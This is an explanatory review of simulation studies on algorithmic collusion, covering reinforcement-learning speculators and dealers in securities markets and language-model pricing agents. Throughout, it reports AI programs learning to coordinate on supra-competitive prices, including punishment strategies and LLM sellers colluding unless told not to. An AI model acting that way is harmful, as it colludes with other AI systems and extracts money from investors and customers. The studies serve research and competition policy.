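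4. In rows where the last price moved strongly, large orders remain the best-rated choice.

A large price movement therefore takes the programs to a part of the table where they trade aggressively. This trading acts as a punishment, even though no program understands it as one.

The main evidence comes from experiments on trained programs in which Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the speculators. The order was about 0.25%, 2.5%, 11.5% or 15% of a speculator's average order. The programs did not react to the smallest shock. After each of the three larger ones, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time. The reaction was much weaker one period later and then faded.

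A trigger should produce a similar reaction to shocks of different sizes. The lack of reaction to the smallest shock is weaker evidence, because the programs record the price in only 31 levels. Under the study's settings, one level is about as wide as the price change from a 2.5% shock. A 0.25% shock would usually have left the recorded price unchanged, so the programs could not have reacted to it.

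Dou and colleagues also compared the programs' reactions with those of rational speculators who use a price-trigger strategy. The two matched closely, but the researchers had chosen the strategy's parameters to reproduce the simulation's average Δ, the length of the punishment and the size of the reaction to the largest shock. In the fitted strategy, speculators punish with a probability of about one third once the price passes the trigger. The programs' average reaction was therefore only about a third of a full return to Nash trading.

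In another test, Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more in that period, at the other's expense. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

These tests show that the programs punish, but not that punishment keeps profits high. The better evidence that it does is the drop in Δ to zero when the programs could not see the last price. Removing the price also shrinks each table from 3,100 rows to 100, so the programs visit each cell far more often. With little noise and no way to detect deviations, they learned to compete. Profits rose when Dou and colleagues gave the programs more information about past prices, values or orders.

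Product-pricing simulations provide further evidence that programs can learn to punish under noise. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) placed Q-learning programs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. Given enough time, the programs learned to start a price war when they observed a low price, whether it came from a deviation or from weak demand. The wars were harshest at first and gradually faded.

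Uncertainty about demand has a different effect from uncertainty about rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) also simulated product pricing, but let the programs see their rivals' past prices. The programs colluded whether or not they could see the current state of demand, and earned less when they could see it. They could still detect deviations when demand was hidden, so this noise did not weaken their ability to punish.

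### How bad luck eliminates aggressive orders

With high noise, programs can reach supra-competitive profits through a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. A program drops a good but risky action after bad luck and seldom tries it again. A single update shows how this works. Suppose a program rates an aggressive order at 10 and a cautious one at 8, with a learning rate α of 0.1, and ignore future profits for simplicity. Suppose also that 10 is the aggressive order's true average profit. The program places that order, and noise traders happen to buy or sell in the same direction. This moves the price against the program, which earns −20:

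new rating = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

The cautious order now has the higher rating, so the program switches to it. If noise traders had instead traded in the opposite direction, the program might have earned 40:

new rating = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13

Both results are 30 away from the true average, but the error from the bad result lasts much longer. A program that rates the aggressive order at 13 keeps using it, and further results correct the estimate to about 11 after ten average results and about 10.4 after twenty. A program that rates the order at 7 stops using it, so the estimate stays too low. Four average results would bring it back above 8. But if the program explores 1% of the time and has 15 orders to choose from, it tries each order at random only about once in 1,500 rounds, so four trials would take about 6,000 rounds. In the baseline simulation α is 0.01, so a single loss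 has a tenth of this effect, and it takes a larger loss or a run of bad luck to make the program abandon an order.

Random price movements affect the profit on larger orders more because the same movement applies to more units. Suppose the asset's value is one standard deviation above average, and a speculator's partner trades the cartel amount of 125 units. By switching from 125 to 167 units, the speculator raises its average profit from 62.5 to about 69. When σ_u is 100, the standard deviation of profit due to noise is about 33 for the larger order and 25 for the smaller one. When σ_u is 0.1, the standard deviation for the larger order is only about 0.03, so the advantage of trading more is easy to see.

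Dou and colleagues describe the bias as a form of unintended risk aversion. In their theoretical version, a speculator trades χ units for each unit of difference between the asset's value and its average. It mistakenly subtracts a penalty of (ς/2)χ²σ_u² from the value of doing so, where ς measures the strength of the bias. For two speculators with a fixed price impact λ, this gives:

χ = 1 / (3λ + ςσ_u²)

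Without bias, χ is 1/(3λ), the Nash amount. When ςσ_u² equals λ, χ falls to 1/(4λ), the cartel amount. More noise makes biased speculators more cautious, which explains why Δ rises on the right side of the U-shaped curve.

Dou and colleagues repeated their forced-deviation experiment with σ_u at 100. The speculator forced to trade aggressively again gained at its partner's expense, but this time the partner did not react, and the deviating speculator returned to its usual order in the next period. The speculators also ignored price shocks from added noise orders. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 had little effect on Δ, although punishment should deter deviation more strongly when future profits count for more.

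These tests rule out punishment, but they do not by themselves establish over-pruning. Noise might instead make the programs' choices close to random, and random choice from the available orders would give a Δ of about 0.68. The reported profits fit a systematic preference for small orders better than random choice. Each speculator earned about 54 per period with σ_u at 100 and about 54.5 with σ_u at 250. Under the study's settings, the Nash benchmark is about 49 and the cartel benchmark about 55, so these profits correspond to a Δ of roughly 0.8 and 0.9.

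The range of available orders probably contributes to these high profits. The smallest order is only slightly below the cartel amount, so even a very cautious program ends up close to the most profitable joint outcome. Two speculators who each traded half the cartel amount would earn less than in the Nash benchmark, so with a wider range of orders, excessive caution might have lowered profits instead of raising them. This does not settle whether better or longer learning would remove the bias.

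### Dealers and noisy feedback

The dealers in Colliard and colleagues' study have no memory, so they cannot punish one another at any noise level. Noise affects them only by influencing what they learn. A dealer who undercuts may earn nothing from a particular client even if undercutting is profitable on average.

Colliard and colleagues varied the standard deviation of clients' private valuations from 1 to 9. Standard theory predicts that greater dispersion in these valuations narrows the spread between the dealers' price and the share's average worth, because a purchase is then weaker evidence of the share's true value. In the simulations, the spread widened. The dealers' average profit per share sold also rose with both this dispersion and the volatility of the share's value. These results resemble the right-hand side of the speculators' curve, where profits also rise with noise.

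Better-informed clients reduced the dealers' profit margin. To isolate this effect, Colliard and colleagues ran a comparison market where clients were just as likely to buy at any given price, but their valuations were unrelated to the share's actual worth. Dealers charged higher prices when clients were informed, but the increase did not cover the extra cost of trading with them.

Colliard and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the dealers' profits. Informed clients buy more often when the share is worth 4 and the dealer earns little, and less often when it is worth 0 and the dealer would earn a lot. Large profits are therefore rarer, so profits vary less. For a dealer who undercuts a price of 5 by quoting 4.90, the variance of profit is 1.81 with informed clients and 2.93 with uninformed ones.

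How easily dealers learn to undercut depends on the average gain from undercutting as well as its variance. At a price of 5, the average gain is also larger with uninformed clients, at about 0.42 compared with 0.29. Relative to its standard deviation, the gain is slightly larger in the uninformed market, so it is slightly easier to detect. This fits the lower prices that dealers reached there, but their costs were lower by even more, so their margin was larger. Colliard and colleagues acknowledge that the larger average gain works against their explanation, and infer that the effect of variance must dominate.

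Rivals are another source of noise, because they keep changing their prices while they learn. To measure this, Colliard and colleagues fixed one dealer's price at 5 and let the other learn. The learning dealer's average preferred price reached 4.90 after about 46,000 clients, and 4.90 was still the most common choice after a million. The program could therefore learn to undercut a rival whose price stayed fixed, even though its sales were noisy in the same way as when both dealers learned.

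Colliard and colleagues connect their result to "artificial stupidity", Dou and colleagues' label for profits that come from over-pruning. In both cases the programs undervalue a competitive action, such as a larger order for speculators or a lower price for dealers, because they learn about it from results that are too few and too noisy.

### Is it collusion if nobody punishes?

Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' (2020) sense, because it involves no punishment. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on product pricing, calls supra-competitive prices "spurious" collusion when they arise in markets where real collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. The memoryless dealers fit this description, and so do the speculators in the high-noise market, where Dou and colleagues'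 theory rules out collusion through price triggers.

Brown's objection that there is no agreement goes further, because it applies even when the programs punish. He also asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. By that standard, neither mechanism counts as collusion. Economists have often used the word more loosely. Green and Porter used "noncooperative collusion" in their title to mean restraint that each firm maintains out of self-interest, although they assumed that the firms had first agreed on it. Dou and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition, though legal definitions usually emphasise it.

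They respond to the narrower definition by arguing that liquidity and price accuracy suffer under both mechanisms. This follows because prices depend on the size of the speculators' orders, not the reason for it. When two speculators trade cautiously enough for a Δ of 0.75, the average gap between the price and the asset's value is 25% larger than under ordinary competition.

In both baselines, most of the speculators' profit came from investors who ignore information. With low noise, the two speculators together earned about 108 per period, all of it from these investors. With high noise, they earned about the same, 88 from these investors and 20 from noise traders. But noise traders would have lost about 20 under competition too, because their own orders move the price against them. The extra profit from the speculators' restraint therefore came from the investors in both cases.

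This reply gives regulators a reason to care about over-pruning, but it does not answer Brown's point about wrongdoing. Antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, as Dou and colleagues note, and neither mechanism leaves evidence of these.

The distinction also matters for remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory or complexity could deter price-trigger strategies but make over-pruning worse. Their experiments support the first part, since removing the last price eliminated supra-competitive profits in the low-noise market. In the high-noise market, the programs already barely used the last price, so removing it would probably achieve little.

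## Does the result depend on how well and how long the algorithms learn?

Better learning should affect the two sources of excess profit differently. A program has to learn a price-trigger strategy, so a poor learner may never find one. Over-pruning is a mistake that a program with more data and a longer memory should make less often. Training time matters too, because a simulation can run for far more periods than a trading firm could observe.

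### Learning rate and exploration

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues repeated the two-speculator experiment with four learning rates. The learning rate α determines a program's memory, meaning how long past results affect its estimates. An estimate is about as precise as a simple average of 200 results when α = 0.01, but only as precise as an average of 19 when α = 0.1. The table shows Δ when both speculators used the same α and exploration faded at the baseline rate. The memory column is calculated from the update rule.

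| Learning rate α | Memory (number of results) | Δ with low noise | Δ with high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 0.01 (baseline) | 200 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The high-noise results match the prediction for over-pruning. At the lowest learning rate, which gives the longest memory, Δ fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 under all four exploration schedules tested, with profits about 2% above the Nash benchmark. At the three higher learning rates, Δ was between 0.5 and 0.9, and exploration again had little effect.

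A rough calculation shows why memory matters so much. In the earlier example, a speculator can trade 125 or 167 units while its partner trades 125, and the larger order earns about 7 more per period on average. With σ_u at 100, the typical random error in the program's comparison of the two orders is about 10 when α is 0.1, 3 when it is 0.01 and 0.9 when it is 0.001. The calculation ignores the partner's changing behaviour and errors in the estimates of future profit, but it suggests that a program with α = 0.1 would often rank the two orders wrongly, while one with α = 0.001 almost never would.

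With low noise, the best learning rate α depends on how quickly exploration fades. A pair with α = 0.001 reached a Δ of only 0.4 on the baseline schedule, but 0.8 when exploration faded more slowly, the highest value in the low-noise market. Pairs with α = 0.05 or 0.1 reached 0.7 when exploration faded faster than in the baseline.

The size of the table helps explain why slow learners need more exploration. In the baseline, random exploration reaches each of the 46,500 cells about 430 times on average. With α = 0.01, 430 updates reduce the weight of a cell's starting value to about 1%. With α = 0.001, the weight is still 65%, so the program finishes the exploration phase relying mostly on the starting values its designers supplied.

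In the low-noise market, Δ was between 0.6 and 0.8 for five of the 16 combinations of α and β, and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the other 11. Dou and colleagues describe Δ as robustly high across the combinations, but that fits only the five. Profits never fell to the Nash benchmark, but with two speculators a Δ of 0.3 means profits only about 4% above it. A Δ of 0.3 is also well below the 0.68 that random choice would produce, so in most of these settings learning moved the programs towards competition. Δ cannot show whether punishment sustained the remaining gain over the benchmark.

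Dou and colleagues call a program with a lower α more advanced, because it uses more computation to learn more accurately. More advanced speculators nearly eliminated the excess profit in the noisy market, but in the quiet market, with enough exploration, they earned as much as in any other setting.

### Other checks on the speculators

The baseline market maker adjusts quickly and never experiments, so the speculators face a fairly stable environment. Dou and colleagues also tested a market maker that used Q-learning and report that their results held, which makes it less likely that the excess profits depend on the market maker's statistical method. Giving the baseline market maker a longer history of data also did not change the results, and the speculators' starting values had little effect.

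In another test, neither speculator could gain by making a small change to the strategy it had learned under low noise. A simple failure to find a better order is therefore a poor explanation for the low-noise profits. The outcome was close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although the strategies were not optimal in every situation off the usual path.

Dou and colleagues also tested speculators that set their own α using two levels of Q-learning. The upper level chose α, and the lower level used it to learn how to trade. The upper levels tended to settle on high values of α, which Dou and colleagues interpret as tacit coordination on less capable algorithms. Either speculator could have raised its profit by switching to a more advanced algorithm while the other kept the same one.

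This result suggests that automatic tuning may not remove the excess profit. But the upper level also learns by trial and error, so it may undervalue a low α for the same reason that the lower level undervalues large orders. Either this or coordination could produce a high Δ. The tuning test also used two programs of the same design. In the 2024 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues wrote that speculators who cannot learn price triggers still collude "provided they use equally naive algorithms".

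### Dealers who explore for longer

The dealers have no price-trigger strategy to learn, so better learning should only make them more competitive. As expected, Colliard and colleagues found that final prices were closer to the competitive level when exploration declined more slowly, and much closer when the probability of exploring never fell below a fixed minimum.

Despite this improvement, prices stayed well above the competitive level in all nine combinations of α and β that Colliard and colleagues tested. Across those combinations, a dealer tried each price at random between about 22 and 1,400 times.

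Undercutting becomes harder to learn as prices fall. If both dealers quote 3.0, one of them could raise its average profit per client from about 0.061 to 0.085 by cutting to 2.9, but the profit from a single client typically varies by more than 1. The dealer would have to try each of the two prices about 14,000 times for the gain to reach twice its standard error. At a price of 5, a little over 100 trials are enough. Trying all 139 prices 14,000 times each would take nearly 2 million exploratory quotes, twice the number of clients in a run.

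More exploration also cannot fully make up for a short memory. With α = 0.01, the estimate for each price never contains more information than about 200 results would provide, however long the dealer explores. Colliard and colleagues therefore tried a version of the algorithm that explores forever and gives each additional result less weight. Prices still differed from the competitive benchmark. Colliard and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the dealers learning at the same time, which keeps changing the profit each price brings.

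Two further experiments support the view that slow learning keeps prices high. In one, Colliard and colleagues varied the tick size, the smallest step between two prices. A smaller tick makes undercutting cheaper, but it also gives the programs more prices to try. When the amount of exploration was fixed, spreads widened as the tick fell from 1 to 0.1. When they extended exploration so that each price still got about 90 random trials, spreads narrowed as the tick fell. In the other, they added future profits to the update rule, which slowed the programs' learning and led to higher prices.

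### Is it collusion or a failure to learn?

Critics of the product-pricing experiments have argued that much of what looks like collusion results from poor learning. Their evidence comes from goods markets and abstract games, not securities trading. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin's *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) replaced price-setting firms with programs that buy, store and resell a good, as operators of large batteries do. The programs soon reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin traced these outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy, and found that a regulator could make the market more competitive by intervening while the programs learned.

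Lambin's *Less than Meets the Eye* (2024) attributes simulated collusion to firms experimenting at the same time. For example, if both dealers quote 5, each earns about 0.304 per client, and if both quote 4.90, each earns about 0.297. Programs that always moved together would learn that the higher price was better. A program learns that undercutting earns 0.59 only when it lowers its price and its rival does not.

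In *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Connor Douglas, Foster Provost and Arun Sundararajan studied even simpler learners, called multi-armed bandits, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs could not see each other's choices, and whether they learned to cooperate depended heavily on the algorithm. Identical programs that never chose at random consistently learned to cooperate, because they always made the same choice and so compared only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Programs that kept making some choices at random learned to defect.

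In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel analysed the inner workings of the Q-learning program behind Calvano and colleagues' result, rather than changing the market. They concluded that the program gave no immediate reason for alarm, and set out the evidence researchers would need to establish that a pricing algorithm threatens competition.

Dou and colleagues respond that most studies of excess profit without punishment rely on programs with limited abilities. They regard over-pruning as a general feature of reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, and say that it persists in sophisticated settings. Their own results qualify this claim, because excess profit nearly vanished in the high-noise market when α was 0.001.

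Other simulations suggest that Q-learning programs are often too cautious. Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute, discussing the speculator study at an IESE business school workshop, gave two examples besides the dealers. In Yang's own simulation of a currency crisis, Q-learning speculators attacked the currency less often. In a 1990 simulation of how money emerges, artificial traders settled on goods that were cheap to store, although theory also allowed a more speculative outcome.

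The critics' explanation fits the dealers and the high-noise speculators well, but not the low-noise speculators. Their Δ fell to zero without the last price, even though both programs still learned and explored at the same time. If simultaneous exploration were enough to produce the excess profit, some of that profit should have remained.

### From simulated periods to calendar time

In Dou and colleagues' experiments, strategies had to stay unchanged for a million periods, and sessions took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to meet this requirement. The table converts these figures into trading time, assuming 6.5 hours a day and 252 days a year.

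| Length of one period | 20 million periods | 50 billion periods |
|---|---|---|
| One millisecond | 5.6 hours | 8.5 years |
| One second | 3.4 years | 8,500 years |
| One trading day | 79,000 years | 198 million years |

A period in the simulation ends when the asset pays off and its true value v becomes known. The program needs v to calculate its profit and to determine whether the last price moved too far. High-frequency firms can trade within a millisecond, but that does not make the first row the relevant one, because trading faster does not make a contract expire sooner.

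Some options expire every trading day, so the last row is the closest match for a single contract. A firm that traded 1,000 such contracts a day and pooled the results would still need about 79 years to collect 20 million results. It could instead value each trade at the market price a few seconds later, but that price would contain further noise and the effects of rivals' orders, whereas the simulated programs learn the exact value every time.

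The dealers need much less data. Their prices stopped falling after about 20,000 clients, although each client also brought a new share whose value the dealers learned after the trade. A dealer that observed 1,000 payoffs a day could reach that number in 20 trading days.

Colliard and colleagues stopped every run after a million clients instead of waiting for the dealers' strategies to stop changing. In their market, no price can remain the favourite forever, because enough clients in a row declining to buy will eventually push its estimated profit below that of another price. The distribution of prices across runs was stable by 500,000 clients. They warn that waiting for unchanged strategies can mislead when profits are random, but expect the choice of stopping rule to matter little in practice, because most of their dealers had kept the same price for a long time.

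### Profits before the programs settle

The reported profits are those the speculators earn after their programs have finished learning, and earlier profits could be quite different. On the baseline schedule, a speculator still makes half its choices at random after about 14 million periods, and that share falls below 1% only after about 92 million. At one period a second, it would take more than two years of trading to reach the first point and almost 16 to reach the second.

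During the random phase, profits would probably be well above the Nash benchmark, but only because the researchers offered the algorithms a narrow range of orders. A real firm would not know in advance where the Nash and cartel orders lie.

In Dou and colleagues' account of the low-noise market, the programs start trading cautiously only after a phase close to ordinary competition. If a firm stopped training its program during that phase, the program would compete, even though it would have learned to collude with more training.

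The dealers' prices, by contrast, start high and fall as the dealers learn to undercut, so stopping early would leave prices further above the competitive level. Limited training time therefore makes learned punishment less likely, but it does not protect clients from high prices caused by incomplete learning.

### Training in a simulator

Yang questioned whether trading firms train algorithms offline for as long as the simulations require, and noted that training in live markets is costly and so likely to be short. Yang also doubted that firms have enough observations, since market conditions probably vary widely from one episode to the next. In the simulation, by contrast, the amount of noise, the number of rivals and the behaviour of other investors stay the same for billions of periods.

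In the July 2025 version of the speculator study, Dou and colleagues agree that training in live markets is impractical, because exploration is expensive, learning is slow and real data are limited. But they say that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them, just as developers train self-driving cars in virtual environments. Computing time is then a much smaller obstacle. They needed at most six hours on 400 processor cores to complete all 1,000 sessions of an experiment.

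Training in a simulator answers the objection about time, but not the one about changing markets. A simulator can produce billions of periods, but the program learns only from the price impact, noise and rival behaviour that its designers built in. A price-trigger strategy is especially sensitive to these assumptions, because it depends on how far prices move when a rival cheats and how the rival responds to punishment. A firm that trains its program against simulated partners cannot assume that real competitors will react the same way.

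Over-pruning is also less plausible when simulated data are easy to generate. A firm with unlimited practice data can use a low α and a long exploration phase, a combination that nearly eliminated the excess profit in the high-noise market. The firm might still prefer a higher α for live trading, because a program with a low α adapts slowly when conditions change. Colliard and colleagues give this as one reason practitioners often keep α constant instead of reducing it over time.

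They also tested how trained dealers respond to a changing market. After a million clients, when the dealers had practically stopped exploring, the researchers widened the gap between the share's two possible values from 4 to 7 for the next 1,000 clients. This made informed clients more costly to serve. The dealers' average premium over the share's expected worth rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients, then gradually fell once the gap returned to 4. Narrowing the gap to 1 instead, which reduced the dealers' costs, did not change prices.

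The difference arises because dealers that have stopped exploring update only their estimate of what their current price earns. If costs rise, that price earns less, its estimate falls, and the dealer switches to another. If costs fall, the price earns more, and the dealer is even less likely to switch to a lower one. Changing conditions therefore don't necessarily undo learned high prices, and a fall in costs can increase dealers' profit margins.

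## What happens when the traders differ from one another?

In the baseline experiments of both central studies, the traders use the same algorithm with the same settings, start learning in the same round and have the same information. Real firms' trading programs are unlikely to match so closely. They could differ in how fast they learn, how much weight they give future profits, what they can observe, what goal their designers set and what type of algorithm they run.

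The effects of these differences should vary. A speculator that puts little weight on future profits is less deterred by punishment, and one that cannot observe earlier prices cannot tell when to punish. Neither difference should affect memoryless dealers much, because they never punish.

### Why identical learners may coordinate more easily

Identical learners go through the same phases at the same time. According to Dou and colleagues, programs in the low-noise market become cautious only after both rarely explore and have repeatedly met each other's large orders. If one program explored for much longer, the other would keep facing random orders. Large orders do well against these, so the second program would have less reason to become cautious. In simulations by Cartea and co-authors, dealers also earned excess profits only when they used the same algorithm and started at the same time.

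An early product-pricing experiment suggests that the age of the data matters too. In *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, Han (2021) let Q-learning programs store past results and learn from them again later. Prices ended up close to the Nash benchmark when the programs drew on these results at random, but high prices returned when they favoured the latest ones.

Identical learners also tend to make the same mistakes. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the high-noise profits to "homogenized" learning biases, meaning both speculators undervalue large orders. Their formula for this bias can be used to calculate what happens when only one speculator has it. The table uses a bias just strong enough to make two biased speculators trade the cartel amount. It shows the row speculator's profit, in the same units as the earlier benchmarks,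 and assumes that each speculator fully adapts to the other.

| | Partner is biased | Partner is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Speculator is biased | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Speculator is unbiased | 0.160 | 0.111 |

When only one of the two speculators is biased, the unbiased one earns 44% more than in the Nash benchmark and the biased one earns 28% less. Their average profit still gives a Δ of 0.64, even though the biased speculator would have earned more under competition. Prices are less distorted than when both are biased, with the average gap between the price and the asset's value 20% larger than under competition instead of 50% larger.

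### Speculators with different learning rates

Dou and colleagues tested this kind of difference directly by giving two speculators separate learning rates, chosen from the four values they had tested with equal rates. They found that, with high noise, the choice of α resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The table above has the same structure, because a speculator earns more without the bias whatever its partner does, but both earn less when neither has the bias than when both do.

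With low noise, both speculators earned the most when each used an α of 0.01, which gave each a Δ of 0.743, and neither could gain by switching to another value. Matched settings are therefore stable when noise is low, but when noise is high each firm has a reason to improve its own program. This stability would not help two firms find the same setting, since neither can normally see the other's.

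These results rank the combinations by profit. They show that a mismatch in a quiet market lowers the speculators' profits, but they do not show that it restores competition.

### Market makers with different goals

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) varied the traders' objectives. Their market makers quote a buying and a selling price around a mid-price that moves at random, unaffected by trading. Customers' orders arrive at random and mostly go to whoever quotes closer to the mid-price. Each market maker sees the mid-price, the time and its own inventory and cash, but not its rival's quotes. The market makers learn by proximal policy optimization, a deep-learning method that adjusts a neural network in small steps towards higher rewards.

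The study has four types of trading agent:

- Agent A maximises its own profit, with a penalty for holding inventory. It trained against a program that changed volatility and order flow to make trading harder.
- Agent B1 has the same goal but trained against a finished version of A.
- Agent B2 tries only to reduce its opponent's reward.
- Agent B★ combines both goals and learns how to weight them. It settled on a weight of about 70% for its own profit.

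Wang and colleagues then paired the agents in a market with fixed volatility and average order flow. They measured profits, shares of trades, inventory swings and the average spread between buying and selling prices. To look for coordination, they recorded how often the two agents' quotes nearly matched, how often both lost money at once and how often both filled orders at once.

| Pair | Average spread | Share of trades | Average profit | Time with nearly equal quotes |
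|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 4.62 | 37% / 63% | 193 / 275 | 0% |
| B1 and B1 | 4.24 | 50% / 50% | 219 / 223 | 47% |
| A and B2 | 4.01 | 16% / 84% | 81 / 261 | 0% |
| B1 and B2 | 3.65 | 24% / 76% | 105 / 234 | 0% |
| A and B★ | 4.63 | 33% / 67% | 172 / 285 | 0% |
| B1 and B★ | 4.28 | 47% / 53% | 215 / 219 | 0% |

Replacing one of two B1 agents with B2 narrowed the average spread by 14%. This average counts both agents equally, but B2 handled about three quarters of the trades. Weighted by trades, the spread customers paid fell by about 22%. B2 also earned slightly more than either agent in the B1 pair, although its own profit was not its goal.

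The hybrid B★ barely changed the spread in B1's market, which was 4.28 instead of 4.24. Differences in objectives narrowed spreads substantially, and so helped customers, only when they led one agent to undercut the other. Wanting to beat rivals does not always weaken collusion. In product pricing, Han found that concern for relative performance made collusion more stable.

Wang and colleagues see no evidence of collusion between A and B1. The training method offers a better explanation for this than their suggestion that the agents cannot influence the mid-price. Colliard and colleagues' dealers could not influence the value of their shares either, and they still settled on high prices. In Wang and colleagues' study, each B agent learned against an opponent that had stopped learning, so no pair had the chance to learn to coordinate together.

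The study has no Nash benchmark, but its market shares allow a rough estimate of one. Judging by those shares, an agent that quotes one unit closer to the mid-price than its rival gets four to five times as many orders. If inventory costs are ignored, two agents maximising current profit would then quote a spread of about 2.4 to 2.9, well below the 4.24 of the identical B1 pair. The B1 agents probably earned supra-competitive profits, and B2's results show that undercutting would have been profitable. But each B1 agent had learned its quotes against A, which quoted wider, and those learned quotes were close to the best reply to A. The pair's high profits can therefore be explained without coordination.

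### Unlike sellers in a product-pricing game

The broadest test of agents that differ from one another comes from product pricing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to set prices for competing sellers. In each round, a model received its unit cost of $1, its previous plan and up to 100 rounds of prices, sales and profits. It replied with a price, a reason for it and a new plan. It did not know how demand depended on prices.

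With two sellers, the Nash price was about $1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was about $1.92. Most experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model. Keppo and colleagues set each seller's patience by stating a discount factor in its instructions. The factor was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one, which should care only about current profit.

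A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Prices can match without being high, and two short-sighted sellers met the 5% criterion at the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues therefore also compared prices with the Nash price. The table shows averages over ten runs for each pair. The Δ column is calculated from the average prices and the demand function.

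| Pair of sellers | Rounds until prices matched | Price | Above Nash price | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 195.1 | $1.80 | 22% | 0.9 |
| Both short-sighted | 159.0 | $1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 140.8 | $1.62 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 151.2 | $1.58 | 7% | 0.4 |
| Larger and smaller language model | 458.4 | $1.78 | 21% | 0.9 |
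| Language model and fixed Q-learner | Never | $1.51 | 2% | – |
| Language model and adapting Q-learner | Never | $1.58 | 8% | – |

**Patience.** Keppo and colleagues derive how patient both sellers must be for the threat of a permanent price war to deter undercutting:

minimum discount factor = (D − C) / (D − N)

Here D is the profit from undercutting for one round, C the profit from continued collusion and N the Nash profit. A short-sighted seller can never meet this condition, so the theory predicts full competition whenever one is present. In the experiment, the price increase fell by only half. In one typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted seller about $1.60, although the short-sighted seller would have earned slightly more at about $1.55.

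**Information.** If a seller notices undercutting only with probability m, its rival must be more patient:

minimum discount factor = (D − C) / [D − C + m(C − N)]

In the experiment, the less informed seller saw its own prices, sales and profits but not its rival's prices. In a typical run, it charged $1.60 and stayed there. The better informed seller briefly tried a higher price, got no response and settled on $1.55. Sales in this game depend only on the sellers' prices, so a sudden fall in sales at an unchanged price would have revealed undercutting, and a more capable seller might have noticed it.

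**Type of algorithm.** Keppo and colleagues first trained pairs of Q-learning programs together, then matched one of them with a patient language model. The Q-learner's table stayed fixed in some runs and kept updating in others. The language model tried to keep prices stable, while the Q-learner's price jumped around, and their prices never matched long enough to meet the criterion. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two methods cannot interpret each other's signals.

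This result is weaker evidence for competition than it seems. For these two pairs, the study reports only the lower of the two prices in the final round, so the average price was probably higher. In the pair with the adapting Q-learner, even the lower price was slightly above the average price of the pair with unequal information, whose prices did match.

The Q-learner may also have been poorly trained. Its exploration faded at a rate of β = 0.004, which allows only about 250 random choices. With more than six possible prices, a table that records both sellers' last prices has more cells than that. A program with so little experience might have failed to coordinate with any partner.

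**Model size.** Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version slowed the sellers down but hardly lowered prices. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady from early on, and the smaller one experimented before following it. The larger model then charged about $1.75 and the smaller one about $1.80. At those prices, the larger model would earn about 15% more, so unequal ability changed how the sellers split the profit but didn't make them compete.

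**Number of sellers.** Three patient language models took an average of 208.3 rounds to match prices, at $2.00, and four took 542.1 rounds, at $1.63. Five never met the criterion for matching prices, and their lowest final price averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the Nash price, but they use the two-seller Nash price of $1.47 throughout. Under the same demand function, the Nash price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above these benchmarks. Three sellers charged what a three-seller cartel would charge. Larger groups still coordinated less well, but even with five sellers, prices stayed above the competitive level.

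### A second language model complicates the result

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each pair. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the Nash price. Prices were 36% above Nash when one seller was short-sighted and 42% above when only one could see its rival's past prices. They take this as confirmation that differences between sellers weaken collusion.

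The differences helped customers by lowering prices, but the mixed pairs came closer to a cartel's profits than the identical pair did. The identical patient sellers charged $2.31, far more than the $1.92 a cartel would choose, and lost many customers. At these average prices, their profits would be only about 7% above the Nash benchmark, compared with about 50% for the pair with unequal patience, about 43% for the pair with unequal information, and 51% for a perfect cartel.

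The sellers' instructions mattered more than their differences. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices fell below the Nash price in every pair they tested and were close to cost in most. They caution that firms may have no reason to add such an instruction and that regulators might not be able to verify it.

### Are real firms as different as they look?

Firms with separate owners and software may still buy the same data, hire people trained in the same methods or build on the same underlying model. Aldridge points out that markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, provided their errors are independent. Programs that share training data or an underlying model may make the same errors, which would not cancel out.

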